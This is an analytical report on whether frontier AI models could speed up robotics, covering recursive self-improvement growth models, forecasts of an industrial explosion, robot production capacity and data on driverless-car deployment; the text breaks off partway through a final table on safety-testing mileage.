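A frontier model can be slow if it trains a small, fast model to control the robot. Berman and colleagues tested a basic version of this by giving models up to four hours to train controllers for the legged robots in simulation. The models wrote the reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour during training, and chose the design of the neural network. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview consistently trained the best controllers, and newer Claude models did better than older ones. But even the best controllers did not make the humanoid stand up from a collapsed position.

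ENPIRE, a system from NVIDIA and other researchers, uses AI coding agents to train physical robots. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes how the agents reset the task after each attempt, check whether it succeeded, study the logs and revise the training code. They can also compare robot models on several machines at once. The researchers tried three agents, built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. ENPIRE could save researchers a great deal of labour, but it still learns from physical attempts, so the number of robots and the time each attempt takes limit its speed.

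Simulation could remove that limit. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) to write robot programs by rewarding programs that worked in simulation. Its success rate at stacking cubes with a real arm rose from 12% to 76%, without any training on that arm. The model learned to combine vision and control tools that work the same way in simulation and reality, so it did not itself have to handle differences between simulated and real images. Stacking cubes also involves much simpler contact than folding cloth or turning a key.

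More ambitiously, Michael suggests that a frontier model could build simulations realistic enough to replace most real-world training. It might also work out the missing movements and forces in existing video, or invent better training methods. One Astra demonstration is an early step towards better simulations. According to 虎嗅网, a researcher gave Astra footage and movement data from a real robot, and Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene and estimated its physical properties. The resulting simulation could model contact and replay the robot's actions. This does not yet show that a robot trained in the simulation would work in a real kitchen.

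### Whether robotics is close to a threshold

Michael's claim of weak coupling still holds for most robot models. Astra's release, for example, did not make π0.5 better at folding shirts. But a frontier model can now also control an arm without a robot model, and in that case the coupling is much stronger. Replacing one frontier model with another changed the block-in-bowl result from near-certain failure to near-certain success.

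How much this supports her threshold argument depends partly on how OpenAI trained Astra, which outsiders cannot check. 虎嗅网 describes it as a general model without specialised robot training, but OpenAI employs roboticists and plans to build a humanoid. If Astra's training included a lot of robot data, the improvement would be due less to general intelligence and more to the method robotics companies already use.

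Michael's threshold also requires much more than a sudden gain on one easy task. A frontier model must either be capable and fast enough to run complex robots or make robot training far more efficient. Astra's results on the puzzle piece and its long pauses suggest that it does not yet meet the first condition. On the second, Michael notes that coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which may mean that progress depends on physical data that no model can infer.

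She also allows that robot models might become very good before frontier models change how developers train them. Two start-ups, Generalist and Skild, provided some evidence for this in August 2026 when they showed robot models that could learn a task from a single human demonstration. Generalist's model also uncovered a bowl without being told to, removing a piece of paper before putting a block inside.

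Phillip Isola, a researcher at MIT, is more confident that frontier models will matter soon. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) lists three common objections to letting them control robots: they respond too slowly, judge space poorly and don't understand physical cause and effect well enough. He thinks these limits are "starting to melt away". The evidence supports him best on spatial judgement. Mythos Preview failed at almost all its arm tasks without a pointing aid, while Astra can place a block and paint from a picture. The tests were different, but the improvement seems too large to be explained by that alone. There is much less evidence that the speed problem is disappearing.

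Isola's main prediction is that robot abilities could spread quickly. Engineers now do considerable work to adapt an AI model to each type of robot, but a frontier model running in a data centre could operate many types after a software update gave it access to their sensors and motors. Isola accepts that specialised systems still perform far better, but his argument requires only that robots which now have no intelligence become moderately useful.

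That would suit some jobs much better than others. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot's own computer, so robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. Berman and colleagues consider fixed arms in laboratories and light manufacturing plausible early uses. An arm that moves a few test tubes an hour can wait several seconds for each command, but that delay is too long for a household robot with a glass slipping from its grip.

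## Economic models and production data: whether AI and robots could speed each other up

If frontier models can run robot arms in laboratories, AI and robots could start to speed each other up. Better AI could improve research on both AI and robots. Better robots could record data for training robot models, assemble more robots, and eventually build the chips, power plants and laboratories that AI research needs. Researchers have measured parts of this feedback loop, but most claims about its later steps rest on economic models or speculation.

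| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI research | Partly measured | AI developers report heavy use and large gains, but estimates of the whole loop's strength come from models |
| AI improves robots | Measured only in small experiments | Claude wrote some robot software far faster than people did, but nobody has measured the effect on the pace of robotics |
| Robots yield training data | Partly measured | More data improves robot models, but nobody has measured how much a fleet at work adds |
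| Robots build robots | Already happens, but its effect on growth is only modelled | Robots assemble other robots in at least one factory |
| Robots build chips, power plants and laboratories | Speculation | No robots do this without a great deal of human labour |

Robots can help build other robots for decades without causing acceleration. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a factory near Mount Fuji where FANUC's robots have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001. World production of robotic arms still takes about eight years to double. Automating assembly alone has a limited effect because making and selling robots also requires mining metal, making gears and finding customers.

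### When a feedback loop produces acceleration

The simplest growth model for this question is:

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and dA/dt is progress per unit of time. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery. If φ is below 1, doubling A less than doubles annual progress, because the easiest ideas are already gone. The exponent λ describes how extra research effort affects progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

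In farming and semiconductors, φ is well below 1, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain the same growth rate. AI could change this by doing research itself. If R grows in proportion to A, then, apart from a constant factor, dA/dt = A^(φ+λ) and the growth rate is A^(φ+λ−1). That rate rises with A only if φ + λ is greater than 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

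| φ + λ | Change in doubling time at each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | about 20 years |
| 1.0 | None | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | about 6 years |

With a sum of 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. Economists call this a singularity. A real technology would reach some limit first, and φ or λ would fall.

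The model also shows why AI's help with research does not guarantee acceleration. If φ + λ is 0.8, progress slows even though AI does more research every year. The condition for acceleration is harder to meet if research effort grows more slowly than technology, for instance because AI can do only some of the work.

### How bottlenecks limit the gain

Suppose AI makes 70% of robotics research ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 37 days, 7 for the part AI speeds up and 30 for the rest, so research would go about 2.7 times faster.

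If AI made 70% of the research infinitely fast, the whole would go only 3.3 times faster. Making 90% of it ten times faster would help more, because the whole would then go 5.3 times faster. In robotics, the part that AI doesn't speed up might include teleoperation, repairs and repeated trials on real objects.

The same problem affects AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computation. Greater efficiency is equivalent to adding automated researchers, but they still have to wait for humans to finish the tasks AI can't do. If AI learns to do more kinds of tasks without becoming more efficient, developers have to spread the same computing power over more work. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if the share of tasks and the efficiency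 both grow fast enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help each other, along with economic growth that pays for more research. It finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The result depends on those assumptions, and full automation of software research is a very large one.

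### Whether AI research has crossed the threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to measure the AI research loop. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable model.

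In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of AI capability on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- **The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.** They estimate this at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

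To reach the threshold, the missing value would have to be about 0.15 (1 divided by 6.5), meaning that each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, doubling efficiency would double research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI gave no benefit when 3.7 Sonnet was released, productivity rose about 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. To reach the threshold, productivity would need to have risen roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

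They conclude that AI research was probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the loop appeared to be getting stronger. The 9% figure probably overstates the average effect, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and because people are only one input to research. But it is an average since early 2025, and each point may now have a larger effect than it did then.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

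Tadepalli's results are similarly close to the threshold. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to exceed 1. He drew many combinations of values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced such acceleration. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by about a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects how little outsiders know about it.

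*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen after AI R&D is fully automated. Its co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They cite estimates from three subfields of AI that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, if nothing else were a bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

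A shortage of computing power could prevent this, because researchers need it to run experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more research labour could replace computing power. The answer depended on their model. When they allowed for experiments that grow along with frontier models, labour and computing power were strong complements, so extra AI researchers would achieve little without more computing power. Time may also limit progress, since a training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

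AI can speed up research without reaching any of these thresholds. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic about doubled is therefore compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. Below the threshold, help from AI adds to the effect of new staff and computers, but progress would eventually slow if their numbers stopped growing.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI developers report large changes in how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, when agents began to write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also report that the share of research and development work Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in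 August.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in the use of coding agents. In July 2026 it reported that their share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on the agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures measure how much the laboratories use AI, not how much faster their research goes. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times faster. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%. It could be smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's work. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more lines do not necessarily mean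 more progress.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's comparison of Claude with human researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing what to try is likely to be a bottleneck once agents write most of the code. Estimates of overall productivity vary more. Technical workers in a METR survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, while Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

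The developers' own tests also show that people are still needed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

METR found another limit when it asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Volunteers had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. They found some improvements cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved little. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement, and spent much of that time on ideas that failed.

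*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot quickly clears those branches and then becomes much less useful. A more capable model can reach higher, so how useful agents remain depends on how fast their reach grows compared with the height of the remaining apples. NanoGPT is a hard test for agents because volunteers had already found many of the easy improvements.

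### Why faster AI research might not speed up robotics

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. The AI research loop needs only the narrow ones, so progress on programming tasks could accelerate rapidly while robots continued to improve at their old pace. A robot learning to handle wet dishes, for example, would still need slow, expensive feedback from physical trials.

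Robots at work could provide more of this feedback. If each worked ten hours a day, the roughly 16,000 humanoids produced in 2025 would record about 58 million hours a year. But under the log-linear scaling law, a fleet that doubled its stock of data every year would produce only steady improvement. Data alone would cause acceleration only if the doubling time shrank, for instance because better robots sold faster and so recorded more data. None of the scaling studies tested whether better robots would have that effect.

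### The argument for an industrial explosion

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, have developed the most detailed argument about robots building robots. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes the case for self-improvement as stronger for physical industry than for software. A possible reason, based on the growth model, is that AI research needs new ideas, which get harder to find, while a factory can increase output by copying a machine that already works.

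In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek review economic models and find that fully automating production, including the production of more machines, would by itself greatly increase economic growth. Automating research would speed growth further, but might not greatly increase it on its own.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay by researchers at Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. The researchers think this could raise physical output about tenfold through better workers, better-run firms and more people doing physical work. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, AI develops manufacturing at the scale of atoms. The second stage is the most relevant to robotics, and the essay estimates its initial speed in two ways.

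One essay uses US manufacturing data to estimate how fast factories could double their stock of buildings and equipment. In 2022 US manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of buildings and equipment it used. If all that output were reinvested in them, the stock would double in about two years. The essay assumes that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four.

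The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself if it worked as well as a person. A simple calculation in *The industrial explosion* gives about five months, and a similar one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives less than six. *The industrial explosion* raises its figure to one or two years to allow for complications, then halves it because AI would replace some of the human labour in making robots. Its main estimate is a doubling time of about a year, although its appendix suggests a few years in real conditions. The latest doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

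Growth would then accelerate if robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs fell in related industries, the essay predicts that the robot population will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first population doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued, the total time would never exceed six years. A growth rate that doubles after every three population doublings corresponds to an exponent of about 1.33 in the growth model.

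Physical growth has limits. The essay estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as people. It uses animal reproduction as a guide to the maximum speed of growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complex bodies can reproduce quickly, but not that machines could.

Critics object that robot factories also need land, energy and raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply if robots made labour cheap. Forethought's researchers reply that their factory estimate includes the value of mining and processing materials, and that industry has usually found substitutes for scarce resources. This answers the claim that shortages would stop growth altogether, but it is weaker support for a one-year doubling time, because mines and power plants may need more equipment per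 dollar of output than factories do.

The assumption of full automation is a bigger weakness. The factory data come from plants where people run the machines and fix unexpected problems. If robots could do all but 5% of that work, the same number of workers could produce at most twenty times as much, because people would still have to do the rest. Figure's robots finished only 56% of their trials in a fairly simple tidying test, so it is too early to estimate when the share of work left to people might fall to 5%.

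The blog Cold Takes replies that fully automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, and robots for mining and manufacturing, might be enough. These activities depend on many suppliers, so the number that need automating might be much larger than it looks. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks, and the pace of automation. A government could delay new mines and power plants even if robots could build them.

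### How many robots factories make now

Production data give a firmer starting point. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated robot output in 2025 and its recent growth.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
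| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and it is much easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are weak evidence of demand for humanoids that can do useful work. If the trend continued to 2031, production would reach about 75 million humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière consider this figure much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

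The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable. Companies buy them for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers have brought prices more than 90% below Boston Dynamics' prices. The market for robotic arms is older and slower, although growth in Chinese manufacturing sped up their production in the 2010s after a long plateau.

### How wars sped up production

Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand was almost unlimited. They compare this with past emergencies in which governments needed complex goods. In the table, a growth factor of 2 means production doubled in a year.

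| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
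| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the most comparable cases, which do not include rubber or drones. Applying this range to current trends gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

The comparison could be wrong in either direction. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more investment than any of these products did. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, a power that robot companies don't have.

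### Factories, gears and the limits on humanoids

A sudden rise in demand would not increase output immediately, because manufacturers would need new factories. In China these usually take 10 to 12 months to build and could take as little as six to nine. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. New factories in most Western countries take two years or more, but companies there could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

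Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factories would take about 40,000 construction workers and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. Neither number is large for the world economy, so final assembly is unlikely to be the main constraint.

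Most components are also plentiful. Manufacturers already make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The tightest limit comes from reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for the force needed to lift a heavy limb.

A typical humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, often used in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went to them. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids produced in 2025. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months and reducer output stayed the same, humanoid makers would reach that limit in about two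 and a half years.

Better robot hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and similar designs could at least triple the number of reducers per robot, though warehouse robots may not need such hands.

Suppliers can also expand. Making reducers requires precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre, but not the clean rooms that chip factories need. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a jump in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

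### Production in 2030 after a jump in demand

To combine these limits, Denain and Rivière assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027 and that companies then spend much of 2028 building factories. This leaves about two years of rapid growth for humanoids and four-legged robots. The ranges below are yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
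|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid range is lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from the wartime comparisons alone, because it allows for the time needed to build factories and make more reducers. All these figures depend on robots first becoming useful enough to cause the jump in demand, and the study doesn't estimate how likely that is.

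Denain and Rivière also leave out robots building robots. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they expect capable robots to shorten their timelines only after the first few waves of production. Their ranges therefore estimate how fast human-run industry could grow, and they neither confirm nor refute the argument for an industrial explosion.

They do show that rapid early growth wouldn't require robots to build each other. In the scenario, humanoid production rises from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million three years later, doubling about every six to eight months. That is faster than the one-year doubling in Forethought's estimate for robots that reproduce themselves. A small industry can grow this fast because it draws materials, machines and workers from a much larger economy. Self-replication would become important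 once the robot industry was too big to keep growing this way.

Even before then, the benefit would depend on which jobs the robots took over. The study's staffing estimates imply that one factory worker would produce roughly 80 to 250 humanoids a year, so replacing those workers would do little to raise the ceiling. Robots that helped make precision gears or build new factories would be more useful.

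## Observed deployment: driverless cars

Epoch AI's production ranges start from when robots become useful. Driverless cars took decades to reach that point. A van steered itself along a German motorway in 1987, and by 2016 many companies expected to offer driverless rides within about five years. Most of them never did, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now gives more than half a million paid rides a week in the United States with nobody in the driver's seat.

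### From a motorway in 1987 to paid rides

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers, and in 1987 it drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres an hour. In 1995 his team sent a saloon car from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic. The car did about 95% of the driving, but a person had to take over every nine kilometres on average, thousands of times too often for a driverless taxi.

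The US defence research agency DARPA added junctions, parking and other moving cars in its 2007 Urban Challenge. Six of the 11 finalists completed a course of about 60 miles on a closed air base in California. Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car without a steering wheel. The project became Waymo a year later. Waymo opened a ride service near Phoenix in December 2018, at first mostly with staff behind the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public rides without them.

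Other developers gave up after a single crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. Cruise, owned by General Motors, started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over as usual, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding part of the crash video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

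### Dated predictions and what happened

Most of the predictions in the table come from company announcements and public presentations. Lyft's comes from *The Third Transportation Revolution*, an essay by its co-founder John Zimmer. The outcome of the 2025 Tesla forecast comes from *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), and Tesla's latest fleet count comes from *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

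| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane: it is hard to imagine finding rules that could replace a driver turning left across traffic | Too pessimistic: Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles by 2010, with people ready to take over |
| August 2013 | Nissan: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Missed: its cars still needed a driver |
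| July 2016 | BMW: fully automated driving in series production by 2021 | Missed: its cars still needed a driver |
| August 2016 | Ford: a high-volume robotaxi without a steering wheel in 2021 | Missed: Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft: driverless cars will provide most of its rides within five years | Missed: Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
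| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed: rides began in June 2025, and the fleet had just over 1,300 cars in December 2026 |
| 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Missed: about 20 were running without on-board staff in June 2026 |
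| Late 2025 | Waymo: a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Unlikely: still "over half a million" in mid-November |

Levy and Murnane went wrong because they assumed that engineers would have to write down the rules a driver follows. Software can instead learn much of how to drive from examples, and laser sensors and detailed maps provide some of the information that people get by looking.

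Optimists were right that the technology would work, but they greatly underestimated how long it would take to spread. Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020, and Tesla now has about 1,300. The pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for him in November 2025 includes a goal of having that same number, a million, in operation.

### Fleets and services in late 2026

Waymo's figures in the next table date from early October and come from *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC article. The figures for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, come from *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) and *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026). The Chinese figures come from *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (Pony AI, 2026) and, for Baidu's Apollo Go, from *百度Q3财报*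 (杨, 2026). Baidu's vehicle count is older.

| Operator | Vehicles | Places | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | over 4,000 | 15 US metropolitan areas | over 500,000 paid rides a week |
| Tesla | over 1,300, by a crowd-sourced count | mostly Texas and Florida | 10 million miles in total |
| Zoox | US exemption allows 2,500 a year | mainly San Francisco and Las Vegas | over 1 million riders in total |
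| Pony AI | 2,768 | China's four largest cities, with others starting | passenger fares up nearly fivefold in a year |
| Apollo Go | over 1,000 in 2025 | 30 cities, some only for testing | 34 million km from July to September |

These numbers are hard to compare because Tesla did not say whether its 10 million miles include trips with an employee on board, though an earlier announcement made that distinction. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September.

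Official vehicle registers can mislead too because, as Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out, a registered car may not be carrying riders. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless operation in Texas and Waymo had 1,321. Tesla had added 200 of its two-seat Cybercabs to the register that day.

Many services also begin short of full deployment, with free rides, restricted passengers or staff in the car. Zoox carried passengers for free until it started charging in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. In Santa Monica it carries only employees and their friends and families. Tesla launched in Austin with a safety monitor in each car and began offering the public rides without one in January 2026. It later withdrew 158 cars in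 the San Francisco area that had staff on board.

### Whether deployment is accelerating

Waymo's growth has slowed. In April 2025 Alphabet announced that Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, five times as many as a year earlier, so rides had been doubling about every five months. By early October 2026 the figure was more than 500,000, so the next doubling took up to 17 months. At the earlier pace, Waymo would have been providing about 2.5 million rides a week by then. Waymo rounds its totals, but even if the true October figure was 600,000, the doubling time was still about 14 months.

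The data Waymo must file with California's regulator are more precise. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of 20 months. Third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's because July and August were weak.

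Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, although they gave fewer rides, and 47.9% of those miles were driven without a passenger. The cars drove an average of about 8.2 miles per ride, with the rider on board for 4.25 of them. Autonomous miles, the measure that Tesla and Baidu publicise, would therefore have shown rapid growth in a quarter when the number of rides fell.

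Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas. Waymo had also suspended freeway trips for more than two months and probably lost some riders as a result. A shortage of cars doesn't seem to have limited rides in California that summer.

Tesla is growing much faster from a much smaller base. It had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas in early June, 589 in early October and 1,507 in mid-November. The number doubled roughly every month, so growth was very fast but did not accelerate. These figures are for registrations, not rides.

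Baidu's deployment shows no sign of accelerating. Its cars had driven over 240 million kilometres by the end of October 2025 and over 390 million a year later, an average of about 37 million a quarter. They drove 34 million in the third quarter of 2026, slightly below that average. Pony AI's fares grew nearly fivefold in a year, as fast as Waymo's rides once did, but a single yearly rate can't show whether growth is speeding up.

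Driverless rides are still growing quickly, but the figures give no good evidence that growth is accelerating. Growth at the largest US operator has clearly slowed, and Tesla's fleet is too new to make up for it.

Waymo's total is also small, at half a million rides a week, or 26 million a year. Lyft alone reported 828 million rides in 2024 and has somewhere between a quarter and a third of the US market, so Waymo provides a little under 1% of the country's ride-hailing trips. If its rides grew by 50% a year, Waymo would take about 12 years to match today's whole ride-hailing market. Its share of all driving is much smaller. If its cars drive as far per ride elsewhere as they do in California, they cover roughly 200 million miles a year, which is less than one in 15,000 of the about 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive.

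### Rare events and roadworks

Ordinary driving is repetitive, so a prototype can look finished long before it is. A typical American, who drives 13,500 miles a year, would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 74 years. Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, enough to encounter it about 33 times. A small test fleet might never encounter it before the service opens.

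Waymo's trouble with roadworks shows how hard such cases are to fix. The company began offering freeway rides in late 2025. In May 2026 it suspended them because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones, and it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for a software update. It resumed freeway rides from the end of July. In November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered another construction closure and a fourth tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists earlier trouble with flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut.

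Repeated failure after a targeted fix is evidence against steady improvement in every situation. METR's comparison found that the distance Tesla's supervised system drove between driver takeovers doubled about every 20 months, but this average can improve while a dangerous weakness remains.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Even a developer with a safe car would struggle to prove it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive. The benchmark was the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths happen at random at a rate of F per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−Fn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, that chance must be at most 5%, so:

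n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 driverless cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years without a single death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Other kinds of proof would take much longer. Tests based on injuries would need fewer miles because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
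|---|---|---|
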